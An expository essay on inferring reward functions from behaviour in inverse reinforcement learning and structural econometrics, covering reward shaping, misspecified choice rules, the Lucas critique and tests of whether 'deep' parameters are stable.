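Assumptions about the form of the reward function can also narrow down which rewards could explain the behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider models in which the reward is a fixed part plus a multiple of something measurable, such as market revenue. If revenue varies enough, the records determine the multiple but not the fixed part. In machine learning, Justin Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the reward should depend only on the state. In the example, this rules out the shaped reward, because the agent chooses between a and b in the same state and would have to receive the same reward for either. Kang shows that their method, adversarial IRL, then recovers the reward up to a constant, provided that transitions are deterministic, the states are sufficiently connected and training reaches its exact optimum. If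 the reward may also depend on the action, the method recovers only log π. If the agent values action a for its own sake, the state-only assumption wrongly assigns that reward to states, with no loss of predictive accuracy.

Economists also usually assume rational expectations and a known discount factor, because an error in either assumption changes the inferred reward. In the example, an exit with a reward of 2 would also give a probability of 0.731 if the agent discounted the next step by half, or if it believed that action a reached the room only half the time.

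Some methods choose a reward function by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) selects one member of the shaping family by normalisation, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion. A convention makes the answer unique and allows researchers to study how fast an estimate converges, but it is not evidence that the agent has this reward function. One common convention requires the rewards in each state to average zero across actions. In the example, it assigns 0.5 to a, −0.5 to b and 0 to the exit, and all three values are wrong. Observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments would be better evidence, and Cao and colleagues prove that it can determine the reward up to a constant.

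### What a wrong anchor does

Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market. The firm pays an entry cost of 9 to start and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each later period of operation, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. Demand can be high, medium or low. The analyst knows the firm's revenue net of variable costs, its discount factor of 0.95 and its exact choice probabilities, but needs one more assumption to identify the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value. Economists often assume that either the scrap value or the fixed cost is zero, because data on them are rare.

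| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry at medium demand | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| The same, with an entry subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, with entry costs cut by 10% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
| Gain to the firm from the 10% cut | 5.4 | −0.3 | 88.8 |

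The shaping formula accounts for both sets of wrong costs. Let h be 10 when the firm starts a period in the market and 0 when it starts outside. Leaving then pays 10 − 10 = 0, and entering pays −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5, so the entry cost becomes a small bonus. Setting h to −110 instead of 10 for a firm that starts in the market produces the last column.

The two subsidies are the same policy in the true model, since 10 per cent of 9 is 0.9. All three models make exactly the same predictions for the subsidy of 0.9, but their predictions for the 10 per cent cut differ. With the scrap value set to zero, the cut reduces a bonus, so the model predicts less entry, as it would for a tax. With the fixed cost set to zero, the cut is worth more than 11, so the model predicts that the firm will repeatedly enter and leave the market to collect it.

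### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Two reward functions that differ only by shaping will predict the same behaviour after a proposed change if, once the change is applied to both, they still differ only by shaping in the new environment. The analyst's choice between them then does not affect the prediction. Adding 0.9 to the reward for entry meets this condition because it leaves the difference between the two functions unchanged. Cutting each model's own estimate of the entry cost by 10 per cent does not, because the estimates differ and so the cuts differ too.

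Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out the conditions for a wide range of changes. They also ask when the analyst can calculate the agent's gain or loss, which requires stricter conditions. For example, doubling every reward also doubles h. The two reward functions predict the same behaviour but give different values for the agent's gain.

| Change | Is the predicted behaviour safe? | Is the agent's gain or loss safe? |
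|---|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Multiplying all rewards by the same number | Yes | No |
| Removing an action, with the transitions unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Changing the reward of one action by a percentage | No | No |
| Changing the transition probabilities | Only in special cases | Only in special cases |

An analyst who knows how many dollars correspond to one unit of reward can safely forecast how many engines Zurcher would replace if each cost $500 more. A forecast for a 10 per cent rise in all replacement costs, including labour, depends on Rust's assumption that these costs are the same at every mileage.

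Labour economists sometimes ask how one group would behave with another group's preferences. Swapping the rewards for only some actions never gives a reliable answer. Swapping the rewards for all actions does if both groups face the same transition probabilities, and otherwise only under a special condition.

A model's predictions can remain correct after a change in the transitions when the change affects only conditions outside the agent's control and the analyst knows how those conditions enter the reward. In the simulation, all three models correctly predict how the firm would respond to a new pattern of demand.

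Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that the log π reward gives the correct difference in value between any two decision rules, because shaping changes the value of every rule by the same amount. In the example, always choosing a is worth 1 more than always choosing b under all three reward functions. Analysts could use this result to estimate how much users would lose if a platform removed an option, without establishing what the users want. The result holds only for the original transitions and discount factor. Once the exit closes, the true difference is zero, but the other two reward functions still give a difference of 1.

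Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested an anchor on real data. In 2013, Paul Scott had modelled how American landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and had set the fixed part of the reward for not planting to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues assumed that a field's resale price measures the value of owning it. Two observationally equivalent reward functions differ by h = V − V′, so knowing V is enough to tell them apart. Using the resale prices, the researchers rejected Scott's anchor.

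The anchored model put the cost of planting at $722 an acre on land that had grown crops the year before and $2,584 on land that had rested for a year. The model with resale prices put the costs at $1,229 and $1,119. The estimates are imprecise, but the second pair is more plausible because a year's rest restores nutrients to the soil. Both models predict that a lasting 10 per cent rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7 per cent. Their predictions differ for a fertiliser tax, which the researchers represented by raising the cost of replanting by a tenth of the saving from a year's rest. Cropland shrinks in the model with resale prices but expands in the anchored model, where that saving is negative and the tax therefore acts as a subsidy.

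## When the assumed choice rule is wrong

In the previous section, the analyst knew how the agent turned goals into actions and had to infer only the goals. Nobody knows how real people do this. They procrastinate, forget things and misjudge odds, and an analyst who assumes noisy maximisation has to attribute all of this to preferences or noise.

### A procrastinator

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 unit of reward on whichever day she writes it and gains R for finishing, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The analyst must infer R from whether she works or relaxes each day. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

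A perfect maximiser would never put off a paper for days and then write it, as Alice did. If R, the paper's value to her relative to the effort of writing it, is well above 1, the best plan is to write it on the first day, and if R is below 1, the best plan is never to write it. Steinhardt and Evans fitted a model of noisy maximisation, with the amount of noise unknown, and updated it daily. After six days, it gave a very high probability that R was less than 1. When Alice eventually wrote the paper, the estimate of R returned almost to where it had been before the first day, because the whole sequence fitted the model only if her choices were very noisy. Making the choices by nine coin tosses would produce this sequence about once in 512 attempts, which is more often than a nearly perfect maximiser would.

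Their second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of something d days away shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + kd). The value falls steeply over the first day and more slowly after that, so people can plan to do a chore tomorrow and then put it off again when tomorrow comes. Suppose that k = 1, that R = 2.5 and that the reward arrives the day after Alice finishes. Ignoring the tiny penalty, her options look like this each morning:

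| Plan | Cost of the work | Reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it today | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Write it tomorrow | −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Never write it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice has a paper to write that is worth two and a half times the effort it takes her. Writing it tomorrow looks best, so she waits. If she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, she does the same every day until the ninth, when she must write it or never do so. Steinhardt and Evans's second model never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper. But someone who didn't care would also relax for the first eight days, so this wrong explanation would predict her behavior well until the deadline.

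### Misread options and beliefs

An analyst can also be wrong about which options the agent had. Suppose a customer prefers brown bread, but on nine days out of ten the bakery has sold out of it before they arrive, so they buy white. A softmax model that assumes both loaves are always available would estimate that the customer values white bread 2.2σ more than brown. Its forecast of 90 per cent white would be correct until the bakery baked more brown loaves. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied such errors and showed that some have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward.

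Wrong assumptions about an agent's beliefs have similar effects. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone travels to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes they knew the opening hours would have to explain the trip by another motive, such as a wish to go for a walk. People who take a drug that is widely known not to work may believe that it does, have picked up the wrong pill or want the side-effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. If a model doesn't allow for forgetting, someone who keeps resetting forgotten passwords might appear to want to reset them.

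### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the standard choice rules are harmless when the analyst has unlimited data. Their weaker criterion for harmlessness is that the inferred reward function implies the same best behaviour as the true one. Their stricter criterion is that it ranks all possible decision rules in the same order.

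Two of the choice rules they studied use a softmax. In maximum causal entropy, the version from the earlier sections, the agent expects its later choices to be noisy too. The Boltzmann rule instead applies the softmax to values that assume the agent will choose perfectly from the next step onwards.

| Assumed choice rule | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
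|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximisation | None | None (the data do not fix the ranking even without errors) |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action has some chance and the best is always the most likely | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong noise level |

The Boltzmann rule can be quite wrong about behaviour and still meet the weaker standard. Suppose a commuter takes the best of three routes 60 per cent of the time, the second best 10 per cent and the worst 30 per cent. The model would rank the last two in the wrong order but still identify the best route. It would fail even the weaker standard with Alice, because she usually relaxes although working is the best action every day.

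Under any of the three choice rules, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can make the inferred reward function fail even the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that nearly correct values don't guarantee nearly correct rankings, although they had presumed otherwise in 2023. Their measure of the distance between two reward functions is 0 if the functions rank all decision rules the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The distance between the true and inferred reward functions can be 0.5 or more, however small the error in the discount factor.

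The proof relies on reward shaping, which moves rewards along a path, as the previous section described. Suppose an agent can walk to an exit directly or through a side room. We can change any reward function by adding 990 for entering the side room and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it. If β = 0.99, the two changes cancel out, so an analyst who assumes this value cannot distinguish the new reward function from the old one. But if the agent's β is actually 0.98, the later loss counts for only 980 at the moment of entry. The new reward function then makes the detour worth 10 more than the old one does, which may change which route is better.

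Wrong transition probabilities can even reverse a goal. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor, where trying to step right takes it straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If movements to the left have the opposite rewards, the two functions imply the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, an agent with the first reward function would go right and an agent with the second would go left.

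These are worst cases. It is hard to imagine anyone who gains 990 by entering a room and loses 1,000 by leaving it. Skalse and Abate accept that limits on the reward function could rule out many such examples. For instance, if only one transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm by the weaker standard. But the limits help only if the true reward function satisfies them.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the choice probabilities can reverse the inferred ranking. Under the softmax, someone who picks a over b 50.1 per cent of the time prefers a, but at 49.9 per cent they prefer b. Confusing the two does little harm if the person is nearly indifferent, but it could do a lot if they care a great deal and choose very erratically. An observer cannot tell from the records which case applies, because they do not show the scale of the rewards.

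### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a more accurate model of human behaviour leads to a more accurate estimate of the reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the human's decision rule, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and estimated reward parameters.

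Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed choice rule and any set of demonstrations, they show how to construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the rule predicts, but whose true parameters are so far from the estimate that the squared error is more than half the largest possible. In their example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which end it prefers. If the agent picks 1, the analyst estimates that θ is close to 1. But θ might be close to 0, and the agent might overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The proof requires the human to have such quirks at exactly the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

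Their second result is more encouraging:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

Here D is the average KL divergence in the states the human visits. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which limits how the probability of each action can change with θ. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found an exception in a grid of nine squares, where going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

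They also prove that D is at most proportional to the human's bias, for example to the gap between the assumed and actual discount factors, but the constant can be very large. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, their formula allows a D of up to 200, even though a model that gave both actions a probability of 50 per cent could never have a divergence above 0.7. The theorem guarantees that the reward error disappears as the model approaches the truth, but its limit on the error of a particular model can be very loose.

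In experiments in three small grid worlds, simulated people walked towards a goal with a reward of 3, past lava and a stopping place with a reward of 1. They slipped in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others cared too little about the future. The error in the estimated reward grew with the error in the model of their choices, but less than proportionally.

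Hong and colleagues also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then tried to infer where the pad was from the network's behaviour. Their estimates of the pad's position were more accurate when the model they assumed was closer to the network.

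Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists in practice. They add that two reward functions with very similar parameters can rank decision rules in opposite orders. The experiments avoid both problems because each has only one unknown number, either the reward at the goal or the position of the pad. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A nearly correct choice rule can be good enough when the analyst already knows almost everything about the goal, but it may not be when the reward function could be anything.

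Larger errors in the choice rule do matter in simulations. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared reward inference from agents with various biases. Assuming the Boltzmann rule for all of them increased the error in the inferred rewards far more than the differences between the biases did. One of the agents looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because it cannot see a more distant one. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one. When the analyst knows the bias, an irrational agent's behavior can even reveal more about its reward than a rational agent's does.

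### Misspecified models in econometrics

Economists often estimate models they know are wrong. In *Structural Estimation Under Misspecification*, Andrews, Barahona and colleagues (2024) ask when the results are still reliable. They imagine an analyst who knows the true process but has to choose one setting of a wrong model's parameters and use it to answer every question about the effects of some variable, such as the price of beer. The analyst can succeed only if some setting gets the effects of price approximately right. The model can still be badly wrong about how other known factors, such as the type of beer, affect demand.

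In practice, an analyst has to estimate the effect of price from data, which is difficult because prices also respond to demand. Economists therefore use instruments, which affect price but do not affect demand directly, such as the distance to the brewery. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues show that the estimates are reliable only if enough of the instruments are unrelated to the other factors in the model, a condition they call strong exclusion. If strong beers tend to travel further and the model is wrong about how strength affects sales, distance will be correlated with the model's error, which will bias the estimated effect of price. The most common instruments in this field are the characteristics of the products on sale, which do not meet the condition. Andrews, Barahona and colleagues knew of no estimated demand model for such markets that met it.

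A model that meets both conditions can correctly predict how much less beer people would buy at a higher price, even if it is wrong about why they like the beers they buy. Such a model is useful to a tax office, but correctly predicting the effect of a price change is weak evidence that it is right about people's tastes.

The estimates also depend on which facts the analyst fits the model to. Suppose the gaps between someone's purchases average 10 days, with a median of 9. If the model assumes that the chance of a purchase is the same at every moment, its median gap is 69 per cent of its average. An analyst who matches the average would estimate an average gap of 10 days, while one who matches the median would estimate 13.

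In *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Andrews and Sanders (2026) fitted a model of price setting to supermarket scanner data. The model has two parameters: the number of products per firm, and a threshold for how far prices can drift before the firm resets them. The estimates depended heavily on which pair of ordinary statistics, such as averages and quantiles of the price changes, the model was fitted to match. The estimated number of products per firm ranged from fewer than two to more than 12, and the highest estimate of the threshold was about ten times the lowest.

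They then prove that, under some technical conditions, an analyst who knows the true distribution of the data can choose statistics that make any parameter value the unique solution. The analyst picks a target value and adjusts each statistic until its average in the data equals its average in the model at that target. This works only if the model is wrong, because the true parameter value of a correct model would match every statistic, and no choice could exclude it.

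The engineered estimates do not look suspicious. When Andrews and Sanders aimed for 12 different targets in the scanner data, the standard errors for the number of products were typically only about 10 per cent larger than those from maximum likelihood. They recommend that researchers always report the maximum-likelihood estimate as a common point of comparison, and explain which errors in the model led them to prefer another method. Maximum likelihood leaves the researcher less freedom to choose the answer, though it is not necessarily closer to the truth. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio recommend also reporting a standard test statistic, because it measures how widely the estimates could vary at a given standard error.

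### When the choice rule is unknown too

All these results concern an analyst who assumes a particular choice rule. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the analyst cannot instead infer the choice rule and the reward function together by preferring the simplest combination that fits.

The records reveal only the decision rule π. For any reward function at all, there is some choice rule that turns it into π, including one that ignores the reward and always produces π. Alice's nine days fit all of the following:

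| Choice rule | Alice's goal |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounting | To finish the paper, which is worth 2.5 times the effort |
| Perfect maximisation | To relax for exactly eight days and then work |
| Perfect minimisation | To avoid relaxing for exactly eight days and then working |
| Habit, whatever the rewards | None |

The last three explanations seem absurd, but simplicity does not exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

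1. Any choice rule and reward function that fit the behaviour can be turned into a program for π by applying one to the other. The shortest program for π is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation.
2. A program for π needs only a few more instructions to become one of the absurd explanations. For perfect maximisation, the extra instructions give a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else.
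3. The absurd explanations are therefore almost as simple as the simplest explanation possible.

The true explanation could still be the shortest, but only by a small margin that depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and π does not contain that information. They conclude that the analyst needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

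Paul Christiano had made a similar point in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined an analyst with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. With this table, a machine could predict and imitate the person perfectly. But to make better decisions than the person, it would have to identify which entries are mistakes. No model of the mistakes can predict behavior more accurately than the table, so predictive accuracy gives no reason to prefer one such model to another.

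### Bob the smoker

Steinhardt's proposal to judge a model by its predictions in many conditions does not solve this problem. Suppose Bob smokes 20 cigarettes a day, and an analyst can predict what he would do in any circumstances. If the price doubled, he would cut down to 15. If the nearest shop were shut, he would drive to the next one. If his doctor offered him a course to help him stop, he would accept it and start smoking again three weeks later.

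Bob smokes and occasionally attends a course on quitting. He may value smoking and also enjoy the courses, or he may want to stop but give in to cravings. An analyst can specify both accounts so that they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Testing further predictions of Bob's behaviour then cannot favour either account, even though they disagree about whether taking away his cigarettes would help him.

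Economists have had this kind of dispute over addiction. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addicts as far-sighted maximisers. In their model, smokers cut down as soon as they learn that the price will rise. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi confirmed this prediction in 2001, using tax increases that American states had passed but not yet put into effect. They then showed that smokers with time-inconsistent preferences, like Alice's, would also cut down in advance. But Gruber and Kőszegi's model implied that the best tax was at least a dollar a pack higher than in Becker and Murphy's, because it included the harm that smokers do to their future selves.

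### Separating mistakes from preferences

Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in 2008 that choices can reveal mistakes, given modest assumptions. The gambler's fallacy illustrates their approach. After a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, a gambler chooses a bet that pays $90 on tails over one that pays $100 on heads. If the gambler cares only about money, no attitude to risk can explain this choice, because heads and tails are equally likely. The choice reveals a false belief, which the analyst can allow for when interpreting the gambler's other bets. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, since someone who enjoyed betting on tails would make the same choice. But the assumption that gamblers care about money is much easier to accept than a complete theory of human error.

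Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to judge people's welfare without a utility function. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Bob turns down cigarettes when he has to order them a week ahead, but takes one when the packet is in front of him. His choices conflict, so neither option counts as better. To rank them, the analyst has to disregard some of his choices, which Bernheim and Rangel allow when psychology or neuroscience gives reason to think that he misunderstood the options. The ranking then depends on evidence other than his choices.

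An analyst can also give more weight to choices that people make on reflection. In an experiment published by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in 2022, participants first said which principles of consistent choice they wanted to follow. They then chose between lotteries, and the researchers pointed out where their choices broke those principles. Many participants changed their choices to fit the principles, which suggests that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. Reflection would help with Bob if he reached the same conclusion whenever he thought about it, but his conclusion might depend on whether he had just had a cigarette. The analyst also still has to assume that choices made on reflection are closer to people's real goals.

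In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data by training a neural network to reproduce how simulated people turned rewards into actions across many similar tasks. The method needed either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that the people were close to optimal. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. The approach is more promising when some rewards are known. For example, an analyst could measure how Alice puts off work that pays a fixed wage and use that to estimate what the paper is worth to her. The estimate would be good if she puts off paid and unpaid work in the same way.

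*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) questions whether people have a utility function to find. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons that a single number cannot represent. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against a career in law. If they valued the two exactly equally, an extra $1,000 a year for the lawyer would decide the choice, but often it doesn't. On this view, a reward function can still summarise someone's choices in a particular setting, but better data would not uncover a true utility function behind them. The paper proposes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected could agree on. An assistant would not then need to know Bob's utility function, but if he asked it to order cigarettes, it would still need some view of whether he was making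 a mistake.

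## What happens when the environment changes

A shopkeeper can predict how many cigarettes Bob will buy next week from how many he bought last week, without knowing his preferences. Predicting how many he will buy under a new tobacco tax is harder, because last week's purchases were his response to the old tax. Economists ran into this problem in models of whole economies, and it became their main reason for preferring structural models.

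### Lucas's argument

By the early 1970s, economists advised governments with large models made up of fitted equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. To compare two policies, they fed each one into the equations and simulated the results. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that such simulations could tell a government nothing useful about what its policies would do. In his notation, the economy follows

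y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside forces, ε is a random shock and θ contains the fitted coefficients. The simulations change x and hold θ fixed. But θ summarises people's decision rules, such as how much of an extra dollar a household spends. That choice depends on the income and taxes the household expects, and these expectations depend on how the government usually behaves. If λ describes the government's rule for setting x, the coefficients are a function of it, θ(λ), and change when the rule changes. In Markov decision process terms, the fitted equations describe π, which depends on the transition probabilities as well as the reward function.

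Lucas accepted that the models forecast well. Forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating them often, ignoring data from before 1947 and adjusting an equation's intercept after a run of errors in the same direction. These repairs work well if the coefficients drift slowly. But when coefficients drift, a model can forecast the next quarter accurately even though its errors in a long simulation can grow without limit, so its forecasting record is not evidence that its policy simulations are accurate.

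Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo had raised the idea before Lucas, in 1938 and 1944. Haavelmo compared a fitted equation to the relation between a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat, dry road. A driver can use this relation without knowing how the engine works, but the relation may no longer hold once any part of the car changes. In 1953 Jacob Marschak worked out which policy questions require more than such a relation.

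Lucas gives the example of a tax credit for firms that buy machinery, which governments offer to encourage investment in a slump. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits in 1967, assuming that firms treat every tax change as permanent. Suppose a machine costs $100 and, using Lucas's rates, interest is 14 per cent a year and the machine loses 15 per cent of its value each year. Leaving aside taxes on profits, a year's use of the machine costs $29. A permanent credit of 10 per cent makes machines cheaper both this year and next, so it reduces that cost only to $26.10. If the credit lasts for just this year, the firm pays $90 plus $12.60 in interest and ends the year with a machine worth $85, so the year's use costs $17.60.

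| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use, credit off | Credit on | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credit, once introduced, is permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Credits come after five years on average and last one year | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| Credits come every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

The cost with the credit off is higher in the last two rows because a firm that expects a credit next year also expects the resale value of its machine to fall. In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to the fall in cost, so the same 10 per cent credit raises investment about 4.5 times as much in the second row as in the first, and about seven times as much in the third. An equation fitted to data from one row gives the wrong estimate of the credit's effect in the others, even if the data cover a long period.

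Lucas applied the same reasoning to the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each firm mistakes part of the general inflation for a rise in the relative price of its own product. Data from a period with a steady average rate of inflation would show a stable trade-off between inflation and output. A government that tried to use this trade-off by raising average inflation would get no lasting increase in output, because firms would come to expect the higher rate.

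### The ranking can reverse

Suppose an agent sets its action each period to its best forecast of a number x in the next period. x follows an autoregression, in which each value is ρ times the previous one plus a random shock with a variance of 1, so the best forecast is ρx. If ρ is 0.9, a regression of the action on x finds a slope of 0.9 and fits exactly. A structural model correctly assumes that the agent acts on a forecast of x, but wrongly shrinks every forecast by 5 per cent, so it predicts 0.855x. The variance of x is 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 5.3, so the structural model's mean squared error is 0.045² × 5.3, or about 0.011. The regression therefore predicts better, and more data from the same conditions would not change that.

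Suppose ρ now falls to 0.3, and both the agent and the analyst know this. The agent's action becomes 0.3x. The regression still predicts 0.9x, and its mean squared error rises to about 0.40. The structural model predicts 0.285x, with an error of about 0.0002. To make this prediction, the analyst needs to know the new ρ, but can estimate it from records of x alone, before seeing the agent act in the new conditions.

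The result depends on how much ρ changes and on what the agent does about it:

| Change in ρ | Regression's mean squared error | Structural model's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.011 |
| Falls to 0.88, and the agent adapts | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Falls to 0.3, and the agent adapts | 0.40 | 0.0002 |
| Falls to 0.3, but the agent still believes it is 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Falls to 0.3, and the agent does not notice | 0 | 0.42 |

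### When the argument has no force

If the change is small, the regression may still forecast better than the structural model, which has errors of its own. With these numbers, it does so as long as the new ρ is between about 0.86 and 0.95, or if the agent keeps behaving as before. Lucas accepted that people may learn of a new policy only gradually, and thought that no model could reliably predict their responses in that case.

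The existing data may also cover the change. Suppose the records come from many periods with different values of ρ, and the analyst knows each value. A regression of the action on ρx then gives a coefficient of 1 and correctly predicts 0.3x for the new period, without modeling the agent's goal or forecast.

Marschak explained this with a monopolist who pays a tax on sales. An adviser can find the firm's most profitable output without separate estimates of demand and costs if the tax will stay the same, or if it has varied enough for the firm's records to show its effect. The adviser needs them when the tax has no precedent. The economist James Heckman later used the name "Marschak's maxim" for the general principle that an analyst should estimate only the combinations of structural parameters that the question requires.

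Rawat and Rust give an example without a precedent, a cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the highest in the world, and its rate has varied too little for a reduced-form model to predict the effect of a cut. In 2022 Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Because the car tax had varied so little, there was also little past evidence to check these conclusions against, so they depend on the estimated preferences.

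Christopher Sims replied to Lucas in the early 1980s that true changes of regime are rare. When a central bank raises interest rates, it has usually done so many times before, and people's decision rules already allow for it, so a reduced-form model can predict the effects. Lucas's own method also has trouble with regime changes, because it treats a new rule as a complete surprise that everyone then believes will last forever. If governments change their rules from time to time, people should expect further changes. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the logic of Lucas's critique also applies to his own method.

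### Are "deep" parameters stable?

Lucas's critique led economists to estimate the parameters of preferences and technology and derive new decision rules from them. They call these parameters "deep" because a change of policy should not affect them. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, pointed out that this stability is a hypothesis about each model, and tested it on American data from 1966 to 1997.

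One test of Lucas's argument compared two kinds of small model. Forward-looking models assume that households and firms optimise and have rational expectations. Backward-looking models, much like those Lucas criticised, predict inflation and output from their own recent values and from interest rates. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it conducted monetary policy. If Lucas's argument mattered in practice, the backward-looking model should have broken down then.

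Estrella and Fuhrer fitted backward-looking and forward-looking models of inflation to data up to 1979 and used them to predict inflation one quarter ahead for the next 18 years. The backward-looking model held up well, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with actual inflation. The correlation was −0.90 for the simplest forward-looking model and 0.64 for a version that allowed for persistent shocks. A test for a change in the parameters in 1979 gave a p-value of 0.35 for the backward-looking model and 0.0015 for the better forward-looking model.

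Estrella and Fuhrer suggest that the shifts in monetary policy may have been too small to matter, or that people may not have changed how they formed their expectations. But the evidence for stability is weaker than it looks. When the test searched for the most likely break date, it rejected the backward-looking model too, with a p-value of about 0.02. Tests of this kind can also miss real changes. In 2001 Jesper Lindé simulated economies in which Lucas's argument was true by construction, and found that a standard test often failed to detect this in samples of realistic length.

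The forward-looking models' failure shows that a model of preferences and expectations can still have unstable parameters. It does not refute Lucas's logic, because these models fitted poorly even before 1979.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, examined a larger model of the kind that central banks use, known as a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Each quarter, every firm in this model has the same fixed chance of being able to choose a new price. They let this chance drift over time and found that firms chose new prices more often when inflation was high. This makes sense if firms decide when to change their prices, since an old price costs them more when inflation is high. But then the chance of choosing a new price, supposedly a deep parameter, depends partly on monetary policy.

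Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, doubted the paper's conclusion because it had let only one parameter drift at a time. When the pricing parameter could move, the central bank's rule could not. If the rule had changed instead, the estimated pricing parameter might have drifted to compensate. In earlier work, Cogley and Argia Sbordone had found that constant pricing parameters fitted the American data well once they let trend inflation drift.

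Cogley also explains why Lucas's argument can apply to a misspecified structural model. A new policy changes the process that generates the data, so the best-fitting parameter values can change too, including those labeled as preferences. In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz made the related point, quoted by Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, that whether a relation counts as structural depends on which changes the analyst has in mind.

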